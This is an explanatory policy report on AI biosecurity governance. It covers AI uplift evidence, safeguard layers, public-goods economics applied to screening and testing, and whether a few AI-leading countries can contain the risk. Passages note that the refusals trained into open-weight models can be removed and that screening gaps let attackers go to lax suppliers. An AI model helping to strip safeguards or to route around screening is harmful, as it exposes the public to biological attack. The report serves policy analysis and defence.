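# Global participation in AI biosecurity governance and the role of countries without advanced AI

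## What is AI biosecurity governance, and which countries lack advanced AI?

AI biosecurity governance is the set of laws, treaties, company policies and technical checks meant to stop people from using artificial intelligence to cause biological harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" for preventing the deliberate or unauthorized making, acquiring or releasing of harmful organisms and toxins, and "biosafety" for preventing accidents in legitimate research. AI biosecurity governance includes older agreements, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons, and newer measures, such as the tests that AI firms run on a model before they release it.

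AI biosecurity governance is complicated because a few firms, most of them American or Chinese, produce the strongest AI models, while nearly every country has laboratories, pathogens and people vulnerable to disease.

### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models are the chatbots and agents that most people know, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. Developers train general-purpose models largely on text, and users can ask them to find papers and combine their findings, plan an experiment or work out why one failed. The worry is that this help could replace some of the training people have so far needed to do harmful work.

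Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and the Evo models generate DNA. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, explains in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that such tools produce DNA and RNA sequences, while chatbots produce text.

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, because a request in words usually gives some clue to its purpose. A sequence model takes in a string of letters and cannot judge intent, so Chan and colleagues argue that preventing misuse must depend mostly on controls outside the model. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a fairly small biological model with good genomic data can do serious design work, whereas general-purpose AI has needed enormous computing power to improve. Many more developers can therefore build biological models.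 Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

The two kinds of model can also be used together. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) noted signs that chatbots could help people operate specialised biological models. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, they tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

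### Where a safeguard can act

The earliest opportunity to intervene comes when a developer chooses the training data. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues consider such filtering useful but not enough on its own, because further training can restore part of what the developer removed.

An AI model's developer can test it for dangerous abilities before release, train it to refuse certain requests, or try to remove hazardous knowledge from it. Most of these tests use written or computer-based tasks, and a high score may not predict how much the model would help with laboratory work.

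Another layer is access. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can vet users, log what they ask and cut them off. It loses these controls with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chan and colleagues therefore rate access as the most consequential layer. Openness is also common in biology. Of 57 leading biological tools that researchers examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

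A molecule designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Many laboratories buy DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check the order and the customer before shipping. This is called synthesis screening. Within laboratories, institutions and regulators can also require approval for risky experiments, keep records, and require a person to authorise any hazardous step before automated equipment carries it out.

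Outbreak detection and response come last, and include disease surveillance, diagnostics, hospitals and vaccines. They work whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak. Even a small attack can heavily strain them. The 2001 letter attacks in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, yet 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times.

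RAND's researchers favour combining several of these layers because they expect any single one to fail sometimes. This works best when the layers fail independently, but some of these can fail together. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, check users or withdraw access, and the remaining protection has to come from DNA suppliers, laboratories and health services.

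### How strong is the evidence of risk?

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomized laboratory trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

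The main endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference of one person does not prove that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also note in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

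Other measures favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model that was not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest drop in success to somewhat more than a doubling, but they are evidence against a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models.

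The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and didn't combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

How long the finding will hold depends on why the participants failed. If they mostly lacked manual skill, better chatbots may not change much. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models should make this mistake less often, so the trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than its recent publication date might suggest.

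Results on computer-based tasks are quite different. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a co-author of the trial recalls in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Chan and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment on eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. These are real gains in analysis and planning, but the 4.16 figure for accuracy of answers is not directly comparable with the trial's 1.4, which measures physical work.

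AI firms publish judgments of their models' risks in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making existing chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. OpenAI treats all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain.

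These findings show that two leading firms now consider the risk serious enough to act on, but not that a user has succeeded or would. A firm that treats a model as dangerous is making a decision about safeguards for a product it sells. The tests behind such decisions are slowly moving closer to laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's newer model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

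Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* on August 6, 2026 that they had used the Evo biological AI models to design complete virus genomes. When they built and tested the designs, 16 worked. All 16 viruses infect bacteria, and such viruses may help treat infections. The result shows that AI can help design a whole functioning virus, a big step up from designing a single protein, but not that it can design a virus dangerous to people. A human pathogen would need to replicate in human hosts, spread between them and cause disease. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone has used AI to design a novel human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it works. They also cite work suggesting that Evo 2's working designs stay close to known viruses.

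There is also evidence of attempted misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company described five cases. Laboratories that prepare for pandemics run similar experiments, so the work may have had a legitimate purpose. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says that Anthropic did not name the countries where the scientists worked. In the same article, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argues that AI amplifies the expertise such scientists already have. If she is right, a trial on novices does not measure the more immediate danger.

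Anthropic could find these cases only because the scientists used a model it controls. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails were in place. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen on its own.

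### Which countries lack advanced AI?

In this report, a low-capability country is one that neither develops frontier models nor has the computing power and staff to test them. A country that develops no frontier models but can test other people's is therefore not low-capability. The definition doesn't depend on a country's strength in biology, so a low-capability country may have excellent virologists and even be home to some of those 1,107 biological tools.

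Building advanced AI, testing it, doing advanced biology, and regulating and responding to outbreaks are four separate capacities, and countries often have some without the others.

The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab can test models that the British state did not build, if their owners give it access. According to Hindustan Times, the lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American firms, and Google DeepMind plans to give it trusted access to its Gemini models.

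India is strong in biology but has no full equivalent of the American or Chinese AI industry. Its government values the country's bioeconomy at $195.3 billion for 2025, and its drug makers have long experience with demanding foreign customers. India has regulated genetic engineering since 1989, though Hindustan Times points to gaps in its rules and questions whether its requirements for screening DNA orders are specific enough to audit.

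*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries by what they can do in AI and what they want from its governance. According to the report, Rwanda has about three data centres and only about 32% of its people use the internet, yet in 2023 it became the first African country to adopt a dedicated AI policy. The United Arab Emirates, by the same account, has the money and computing infrastructure that Rwanda lacks but still depends on foreign technology.

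Cai and Guan judge countries' AI capability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and sort countries into three tiers (low, medium and medium-high). They leave out a "high" tier because almost no country in the Global South comes near the United States or China in all five areas. They then combine capability with policy priorities to get four types. The ranks below come from Oxford Insights' 2025 index of how ready governments in 195 economies are to use AI.

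| Type and main priority | AI capability | Examples | Readiness rank | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first: AI for growth and public services | Low to medium | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | 68–96 | 3–28 |
| Rule-balancing: flexible regional rules | Medium | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Philippines | 34–46 | 42–198 |
| Sovereignty-shaping: their own rules and infrastructure | Medium-high | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia | 15–27 | 57–296 |
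| External-embedding: rules adopted from outside | Weak | Uruguay, Costa Rica, Fiji, Cambodia | 55–118 | 10–12 (none given for Fiji) |

The types are a rough guide to capability and shouldn't serve as a ranking. Cai and Guan place Uruguay, 55th on the readiness index, in the weakest group, but they place South Africa, 65th, among the strongest on selected issues. The types also don't directly measure whether a country can test a frontier model for biological risk. Most countries in the low tier, and the small island states, almost certainly meet the definition of low-capability. Countries in the medium tier need to be assessed case by case. India and Brazil are borderline because they don't compete at the frontier but have computing power and trained people they could use for testing.

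"Global South" and "low-capability" therefore describe overlapping but different groups of countries. Cai and Guan's report includes Singapore because of its role in Southeast Asian rule-making, but Singapore has a high income and ranks seventh in the world for readiness. They concede that Singapore and the Gulf states fit the usual picture of the Global South badly. Conversely, a small, rich European state with no frontier developer and no testing staff would count as low-capability but not as part of the Global South. None of the five measures concerns biology, so a country's AI tier does not indicate how much its laboratories could contribute to a safeguard or a disaster.

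Sources differ on whose agreement effective safeguards need. If the main danger comes from frontier models on the servers of a few firms, the governments that oversee those firms could address much of it among themselves. Pannu and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because once a dangerous AI-generated design becomes public, groups or countries that don't comply with synthesis screening could use it. Hindustan Times argues for steps that don't need every state's signature, because the BWC has gone a quarter-century without an agreed verification system. Cai and Guan complicate both positions by arguing that developing countries gain little from signing agreements unless they can also evaluate models and regulate what they buy. A state without those abilities might sign a safeguard and still be unable to apply it.

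## Which safeguards need every country, and which need only a few?

When one country can't apply a safeguard, the effect on other countries depends on how their efforts combine. If each country's efforts add to the total protection, the others lose only the share that country would have contributed. If one gap is enough to let the harm through, they may lose the whole benefit.

Economists have studied this problem for public goods, which are benefits that reach people whether or not they pay and that don't shrink as more people enjoy them. Examples include a stable climate and a world without smallpox. Since a country gets the benefit either way, it has a reason to free-ride, or let others pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive in AI, where a firm pays for its own precautions but much of the benefit goes to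 other people.

### How contributions combine

Economists long assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets everyone's level of protection, while under the best-shot rule the largest does. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries, and X is the protection they all receive.

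| Rule | Formula | Plain example | X if three countries contribute 2, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases: a tonne counts the same wherever a country cuts it | 15 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Dykes around an island: the sea comes in over the lowest one | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid: one system that works protects everyone | 8 |

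The island is Hirshleifer's illustration, and later work such as *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* still uses it. In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods into the same three groups. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), who reviewed the book, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that their absence would not ruin an effort on climate change. Polio eradication is different, because it fails if the virus survives in even one country.

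The strict weakest-link rule is harsh. If the country that contributes 8 raises its effort to 20, X stays at 2. Real cases are often milder, and economists call these weaker-link goods. Low contributors matter most, but the others still count. In a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) gives a formula that covers them:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the smallest contribution, x₂ is the next smallest, and so on, and the weights w get smaller from one term to the next. The formula is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the strict weakest link if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the total for the three countries in the table is 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5. One more unit of effort adds 1 to the total if it comes from the least protected country, but only 0.25 if it comes from the best protected one.

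Any country can spoil a weakest-link good, but a country that contributes nothing also gets nothing, so it can't free-ride. Hirshleifer concluded that countries come closest to supplying the ideal amount when the good is weakest-link, less close when it depends on the sum of contributions, and least close when it is best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people in a laboratory and found strong support.

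Nobody can tell governments how much laboratory security or screening is enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants didn't know what level they had to reach. The uncertainty especially hurt weakest-link groups, where nobody could make up for one low contributor, but it didn't change contributions in groups where everyone's contributions were added together. Non-binding pledges helped both kinds of group, and helped weakest-link groups more.

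The other difficulty is poverty. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), an economic analysis of the pandemic, uses small games to analyze it. In one, two countries can each pay 5 to set up a quarantine, and each gains 7 if both do, for a net gain of 2. A country that pays alone loses 5. Neither gains by cheating if the other pays, but a country should pay only if it thinks the other is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to do so. Reassuring each country that the other will pay would solve this problem.

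Reassurance doesn't help if one of the countries can't afford a quarantine. A rich country would have to spend 10 to cover both countries and would gain only 7, so it declines. If two rich countries could each cover the cost for everyone, each would prefer to leave it to the other, and every additional poor country raises the cost. A rich country with enough at stake will still pay. In one version with four poor countries, a country that values the result at 28 pays the full 25, even though another rich country benefits without paying.

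The campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly failed, even though its benefits far exceeded its cost. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), international assistance for eradication totaled $98 million in 1967 dollars, while eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $150 million a year to the United States. The United States could therefore have paid for all the international assistance and recovered its money in under a year. Instead, voluntary contributions were small, and the poor countries where the disease persisted bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home.

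### Sorting the safeguards

The table applies these rules to the main points where a safeguard can act. The labels are judgments, and some differ from those in the economic literature.

| Control point | Type | Who has to cooperate | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed frontier model | Weakest link within a small group | The few firms that build such models, and their governments | One firm's tests protect all its users, but one careless firm can expose everyone |
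| Restricting an open-weight model | Close to a strict weakest link | Every developer able to build a dangerous model | One release can reach users anywhere |
| Screening DNA and RNA sales | Weaker link | Countries that host suppliers or makers of DNA-printing machines | Lax sellers matter most, but every strict seller closes off an option |
| Securing laboratories | Weaker link | Countries with high-risk laboratories | Every site adds some risk, and the worst sites add most |
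| Detecting outbreaks | Weaker link | Nearly every country | An outbreak can start anywhere, and other countries will notice it later |
| Inventing a vaccine | Best shot, or nearly so | One capable country or a few partners | Others can use a successful design |
| Delivering a vaccine | Weaker link; strict weakest link for eradication | Nearly every country, with money from richer ones | Disease can persist and change where few people have protection |

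A low-capability country can benefit from tests of closed frontier models even if it took no part in them. If a firm runs one model on its own servers for customers in Kenya and the United States, a safeguard in that model can protect people in both countries. Only a handful of firms and governments can do this testing. Blomquist and colleagues note that powerful states may form a "privileged group", the economists' term for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They also warn that such states could intensify the race between them if each acts alone.

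The number of developers who have to agree on safeguards for open-weight models depends on how many can build a dangerous one. That number is small for frontier models and much larger for biological AI models.

Laboratories at the highest level of containment are spread across more countries than frontier AI developers are. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) cites a King's College London count of 51 such laboratories in 27 countries as of 2023. Of those countries, 21 scored high on preventing accidents, 12 on preventing theft and misuse, and only Canada on oversight of research that could also be used to cause harm. The United States, which leads in AI, is one of the 27 countries, so it did not score high on oversight of such research.

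Laboratory security is a weaker-link good because the least secure laboratory adds the most risk, and the others also contribute. Suppose that 50 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a serious escape in a given year. The chance of at least one escape is then about 4.9%. If one of the 50 has a 2% chance instead, the total rises to about 6.7%. That laboratory is twenty times as likely to have an escape as any other, but the other 49 together still account for most of the total risk.

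*COVID-19 Activities* treats tracking outbreaks as a weakest-link task. That label fits the country where an outbreak begins, but other countries can still detect the disease later, when travellers bring it in. Barrett recalls that the Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret and that the disease spread around the world within weeks. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China broke no duty to report. Nobody knows where the next outbreak will start, so there is a case for improving detection even in countries with little biotechnology.

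A vaccine needs only one country to invent it, but many countries to use it. American research produced both the main polio vaccines, which countries around the world have used. According to Barrett, a single country will probably pay to develop a vaccine if its own benefit is greater than the cost. That condition often fails for diseases that afflict only poor countries. In 2000, just 10% of research funds went to the 90% of the world's disease burden that fell on the poorest people. So an attack with a disease that threatened rich countries would probably prompt a vaccine, while an attack that threatened only a poor region might not.

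Less effective vaccines can also be useful, so vaccine development is "better-shot" rather than strictly best-shot. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of these vaccines needed fewer doses or could be stored at warmer temperatures. But a dose, unlike a vaccine design, is a private good, because only one person can use it and the seller can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. Even after a vaccine is invented, poor countries can go without doses while rich countries have them, which gives the disease more chances to produce new variants.

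### A worked example

Screening is the hardest of these safeguards to judge by intuition, and some arithmetic helps. Suppose that a share s of suppliers screen their orders, and that each of them catches a bad request with probability d. Someone who picks a supplier at random meets a refusal with probability s·d, because the supplier has to be one that screens and the screening has to work. If this person tries k suppliers, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is (s·d)ᵏ. The chance that at least one request succeeds is therefore:

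1 − (s·d)ᵏ

The table uses made-up coverage figures and sets d at 0.9. In the last column, the first supplier to refuse a request warns the others, and every supplier that screens then recognises the customer and refuses.

| Share of suppliers that screen | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts with shared warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% | 71% |
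| 90% | 19% | 65% | 47% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% | 10% |

Each additional tenth of the market that screens orders cuts a person's chance of success on a single attempt by nine percentage points, whether those suppliers are among the first to join or the last. If the person tries five times, the last suppliers to join make the most difference. Going from no screening to 80% coverage cuts the chance of success from 100% to 81%, and covering the remaining 20% cuts it to 41%. Better detection would only partly make up for the missing suppliers. If screening never failed but covered only 80% of the market, a person who tried five times would still succeed 67% of the time.

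When suppliers share warnings, the attempts are no longer independent. If every supplier screens, a person refused once will be refused everywhere, so their chance of getting the order filled drops from 41% to 10%, however many suppliers they try. If only 80% of suppliers screen, it drops only from 81% to 71%, because one supplier in five still fills any order.

If the suppliers that don't screen at least acted on other suppliers' warnings, however, the figure at 80% coverage would fall to 28%, the same as for a single attempt. A supplier that can't afford its own screening could therefore still make a large difference by heeding others' warnings. Chan and colleagues already count examining orders together, not just one by one, among the main duties of DNA suppliers.

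The formula also assumes that people choose suppliers at random, but the value of screening in 80% of the market depends heavily on what attackers know and how much risk they will take. If they know which suppliers don't screen, they can go straight to one, which makes screening a strict weakest-link good, where any coverage short of 100% fails. Partial coverage helps a lot when attackers fear exposure, because they may stop after one refusal. Even someone whose order succeeds is still a long way from a working weapon.

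### Does the least regulated country set the world's risk?

Many arguments for including every country assume that bad actors will find the countries left out. Patrick and Barton warn that, without a worldwide regime for DNA screening, bad actors can avoid strict countries and look for places with weak rules or none. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a related worry that states with lighter rules might gain an edge in AI, and that others might then loosen theirs in a race to the bottom.

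Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods goes further and classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country would leave all others vulnerable. This is a sound point about contagious diseases, though not every biological weapon spreads from person to person. But the weakest-link formula also depends on where attackers can work. If the least regulated country set the world's risk, better safeguards everywhere else would achieve nothing, and that holds only if attackers could move their work to that country and succeed there.

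Patrick and Barton judge that making and using a deadly virus is still beyond the vast majority of amateurs, who would need the right genetic material, specialised knowledge, good equipment and money. Moving abroad might remove one obstacle, such as a supplier that refuses an order, but an amateur would still lack the skill and would have to find premises, equipment and trustworthy help in an unfamiliar place. A country with few rules may also have few of the laboratories and services that the work requires.

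The past cases that Patrick and Barton describe mostly fit this picture. In 1984 a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to carry out a biological attack in Tokyo in the 1990s. The sender of the 2001 letters was an American government scientist whose job gave him access to a laboratory of the highest containment level. In 2018 German authorities stopped a jihadist plot in Cologne. These attackers acted in countries with strong institutions.

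These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because there are few of them and the earlier attackers had hardly any DNA screening to evade. Al-Qaeda, which also ran rudimentary experiments with pathogens, was based in Afghanistan under the Taliban, so a group with money and a safe haven can take advantage of weak government. States are a separate problem, because a government that wants biological weapons doesn't need to look for a lax jurisdiction. The American government believes that Russia and North Korea have secret biological weapons programmes.

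In other fields, activity does move when rules differ. Barrett describes "trade leakage" in pollution control, in which cutting emissions raises a country's industrial costs and production shifts to countries that don't cut theirs. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, expects AI companies to look for permissive jurisdictions too, and points to American stem-cell research, which fell behind after restrictions in 2001. But much of this evidence concerns lawful businesses, which can compare legal systems, hire local staff and move openly, while a person planning an attack has to do all of this in secret.

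Money laundering is a closer comparison because it is illegal. The United States and its allies set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat it, and the group classifies jurisdictions by whether they cooperate. According to Patrick and Barton, this classification has become a de facto global standard. Governments evidently took the danger from lax jurisdictions seriously. But money can be moved electronically, which is far easier than moving a laboratory, so the comparison suits AI models better than biology.

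Governments can also prevent displacement if they plan for it. When industrial countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they worried that production would move to developing countries outside the agreement. In 1990 they amended the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Barrett considers the result a spectacular success. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes for the chemicals made the phase-out easier, an advantage that not every biological safeguard may have.

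The risk of displacement to countries with weak rules is greatest for open-weight models, because they cross borders most easily and a single lax developer can undo the caution of the rest. The risk is lower for DNA sales, because an order has to pass through payment, shipping and often customs, which gives several people a chance to notice it. It is lowest for laboratories, where the work requires someone with the right training to be there in person, and where accidents may be a bigger worry than visiting attackers.

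Better AI could change this ranking. The trial of mid-2025 models suggests that a lack of skill still held novices back. If later models supply more of that skill, more people will be able to use a lax supplier abroad, and DNA screening will be closer to a strict weakest-link good.

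## Can a few AI-leading countries contain the risk by themselves?

Safeguards on frontier AI models involve fewer governments than safeguards at any other point, because so few firms can build these models. A small-group arrangement would leave the rules to those firms and their home states, and would require nothing of low-capability countries. It could work well for models that stay on their developers' servers, but would work less well for models that anyone can download and for the many biological AI models that come out of universities.

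### The case for a small group

In *AI and biosecurity*, a policy paper in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked governments to require tests of the most advanced biological AI models before release. They doubted that voluntary promises would be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and model developers often lack biosecurity expertise. Under their proposal for the United States, a federal agency would start from a presumption in favour of openness, but would send a narrow class of models for independent evaluation and could impose safety measures. Evaluators could use harmless stand-ins, because making a dangerous organism to test a model would itself be dangerous.

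Of 59 publications describing biological models, 83% had an author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany, and 58% had one in the United States. US-based authors helped develop 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power. A US law alone could therefore have covered most of the largest biological models of the time.

Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to align their rules, since developers could otherwise pick the country with the weakest ones. But they think the leading AI countries should prioritise effective evaluations, "even if they come at some cost to international uniformity". Tom Inglesby, a co-author who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes a similar sequence in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), in which the leading countries set up their own systems first, with international harmonisation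 as the eventual aim.

A hypothetical example shows why this order could make sense. Suppose a strict test stops 80% of the dangerous models it checks and covers 90% of developers, while a weaker test that every country accepts stops 50% and covers all developers. The strict test would stop 72% of dangerous models overall, compared with 50% for the weaker one. Starting with the small group is therefore better if each model that gets through does about the same harm. If a single uncontrolled model is enough to put everyone at risk, neither test is good enough.

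Small groups are also more likely to agree. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder and that the United Nations, with its diffuse membership, is the wrong place to start. In a forum that decides by consensus, a state with no AI developers could block a rule that would place no burden on it, perhaps to win a concession on another issue. AI firms also release new models every few months, so a long negotiation may produce rules for models that hardly anyone still uses.

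Checking compliance should be easier too, because inspectors would only have to visit a few firms. Some checks need no agreement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly evaluated a new model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, which planned to publish its weights by late July. The model scored well below the most recent frontier models on preliminary tests of hacking ability. The evaluation didn't cover biology, though, and neither body had authority over a Chinese firm's release.

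A single inspection would not be enough. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tracks how often AI models refuse risky biology requests. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the scores change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. An inspector would need continuing access, which even a friendly government might hesitate to give a rival.

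### Keeping dangerous details confidential

A test for dangerous biological abilities has to specify what counts as dangerous, and a detailed specification could help someone who wants to do harm. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from true information reaching someone who could misuse it. More people see the details when more governments help write the test.

If each state that receives a confidential document has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% with five states and about 61% with 190. In practice, states differ in how well they keep secrets, and a state in the small group might misuse the document. Still, circulating such documents widely is hard to justify.

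A large forum can do much of its work without access to hazardous information. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from the public version, but researchers with a legitimate interest can request them. Governments could split their work in a similar way. A treaty open to every state could oblige firms to test models before release, while a small technical body kept the test questions secret. Information hazards are therefore a good reason to limit who sees the tests, but not who agrees to the rule. However, states outside the technical body would have to trust its findings.

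### Models that anyone can download

A firm that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use the model. Its home government also loses control, because it could reach users only through the firm. The government can still fine the firm or make it take the weights down, but it can't recall copies already downloaded, and users can often remove the refusals the developer trained into the model.

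*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the risk of misuse from open-weight models persistent and irreversible. The last chance for the developer's home country to act is therefore before release. How much time other countries have depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many tests of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* collects the earlier and later estimates.

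| Source | Published | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, two more recent models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

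None of these estimates measures the lag for biological misuse, which could be shorter or longer. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The trend is also unclear, because Epoch's latest cyber estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. A few months may be enough to repair software. DNA suppliers might also update their checks in that time, but a country could not train laboratory inspectors or build a disease surveillance system.

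Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has already settled the dispute over who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. That claim goes further than AISI's evidence, which shows a large jump in ability when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026 but doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match it. SecureBio makes the more limited claim that, in biology, the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

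The leading open-weight models in these measurements come from Chinese firms. In April 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. An agreement among the United States and its allies, however strict, would not bind the Chinese developers. An agreement that included China could bind them and would still have only a few members. Open-weight models are therefore a strong reason to include China, but a much weaker reason to include countries with no developer near the frontier.

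### Biological models and their missing safeguards

Biological AI models are harder for a small group of countries to cover. Fewer than 3% of these models have safeguards against misuse, according to *Biological*, an overview by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Villalobos and Atanasov reported the same share in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), based on a dataset of more than 360 models.

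In the newer Epoch database, a similar share of models have safeguards: 3.2%, or about 38 of 1,196. More than half of those 38 are frontier chatbots, 95% of which have safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models have any. Some of these safeguards are easy to undo, and Epoch AI did not assess how well they work.

Nearly half of the biological models in the database design proteins or small molecules, often for medicines, and many may need no safeguard, so the 97% figure is not the share of models that are dangerous. A better guide is the International AI Safety Report's finding, as summarised in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one leading tool in seven therefore had both traits. Villalobos and Atanasov add that the most capable models tend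 to have more safeguards than the rest.

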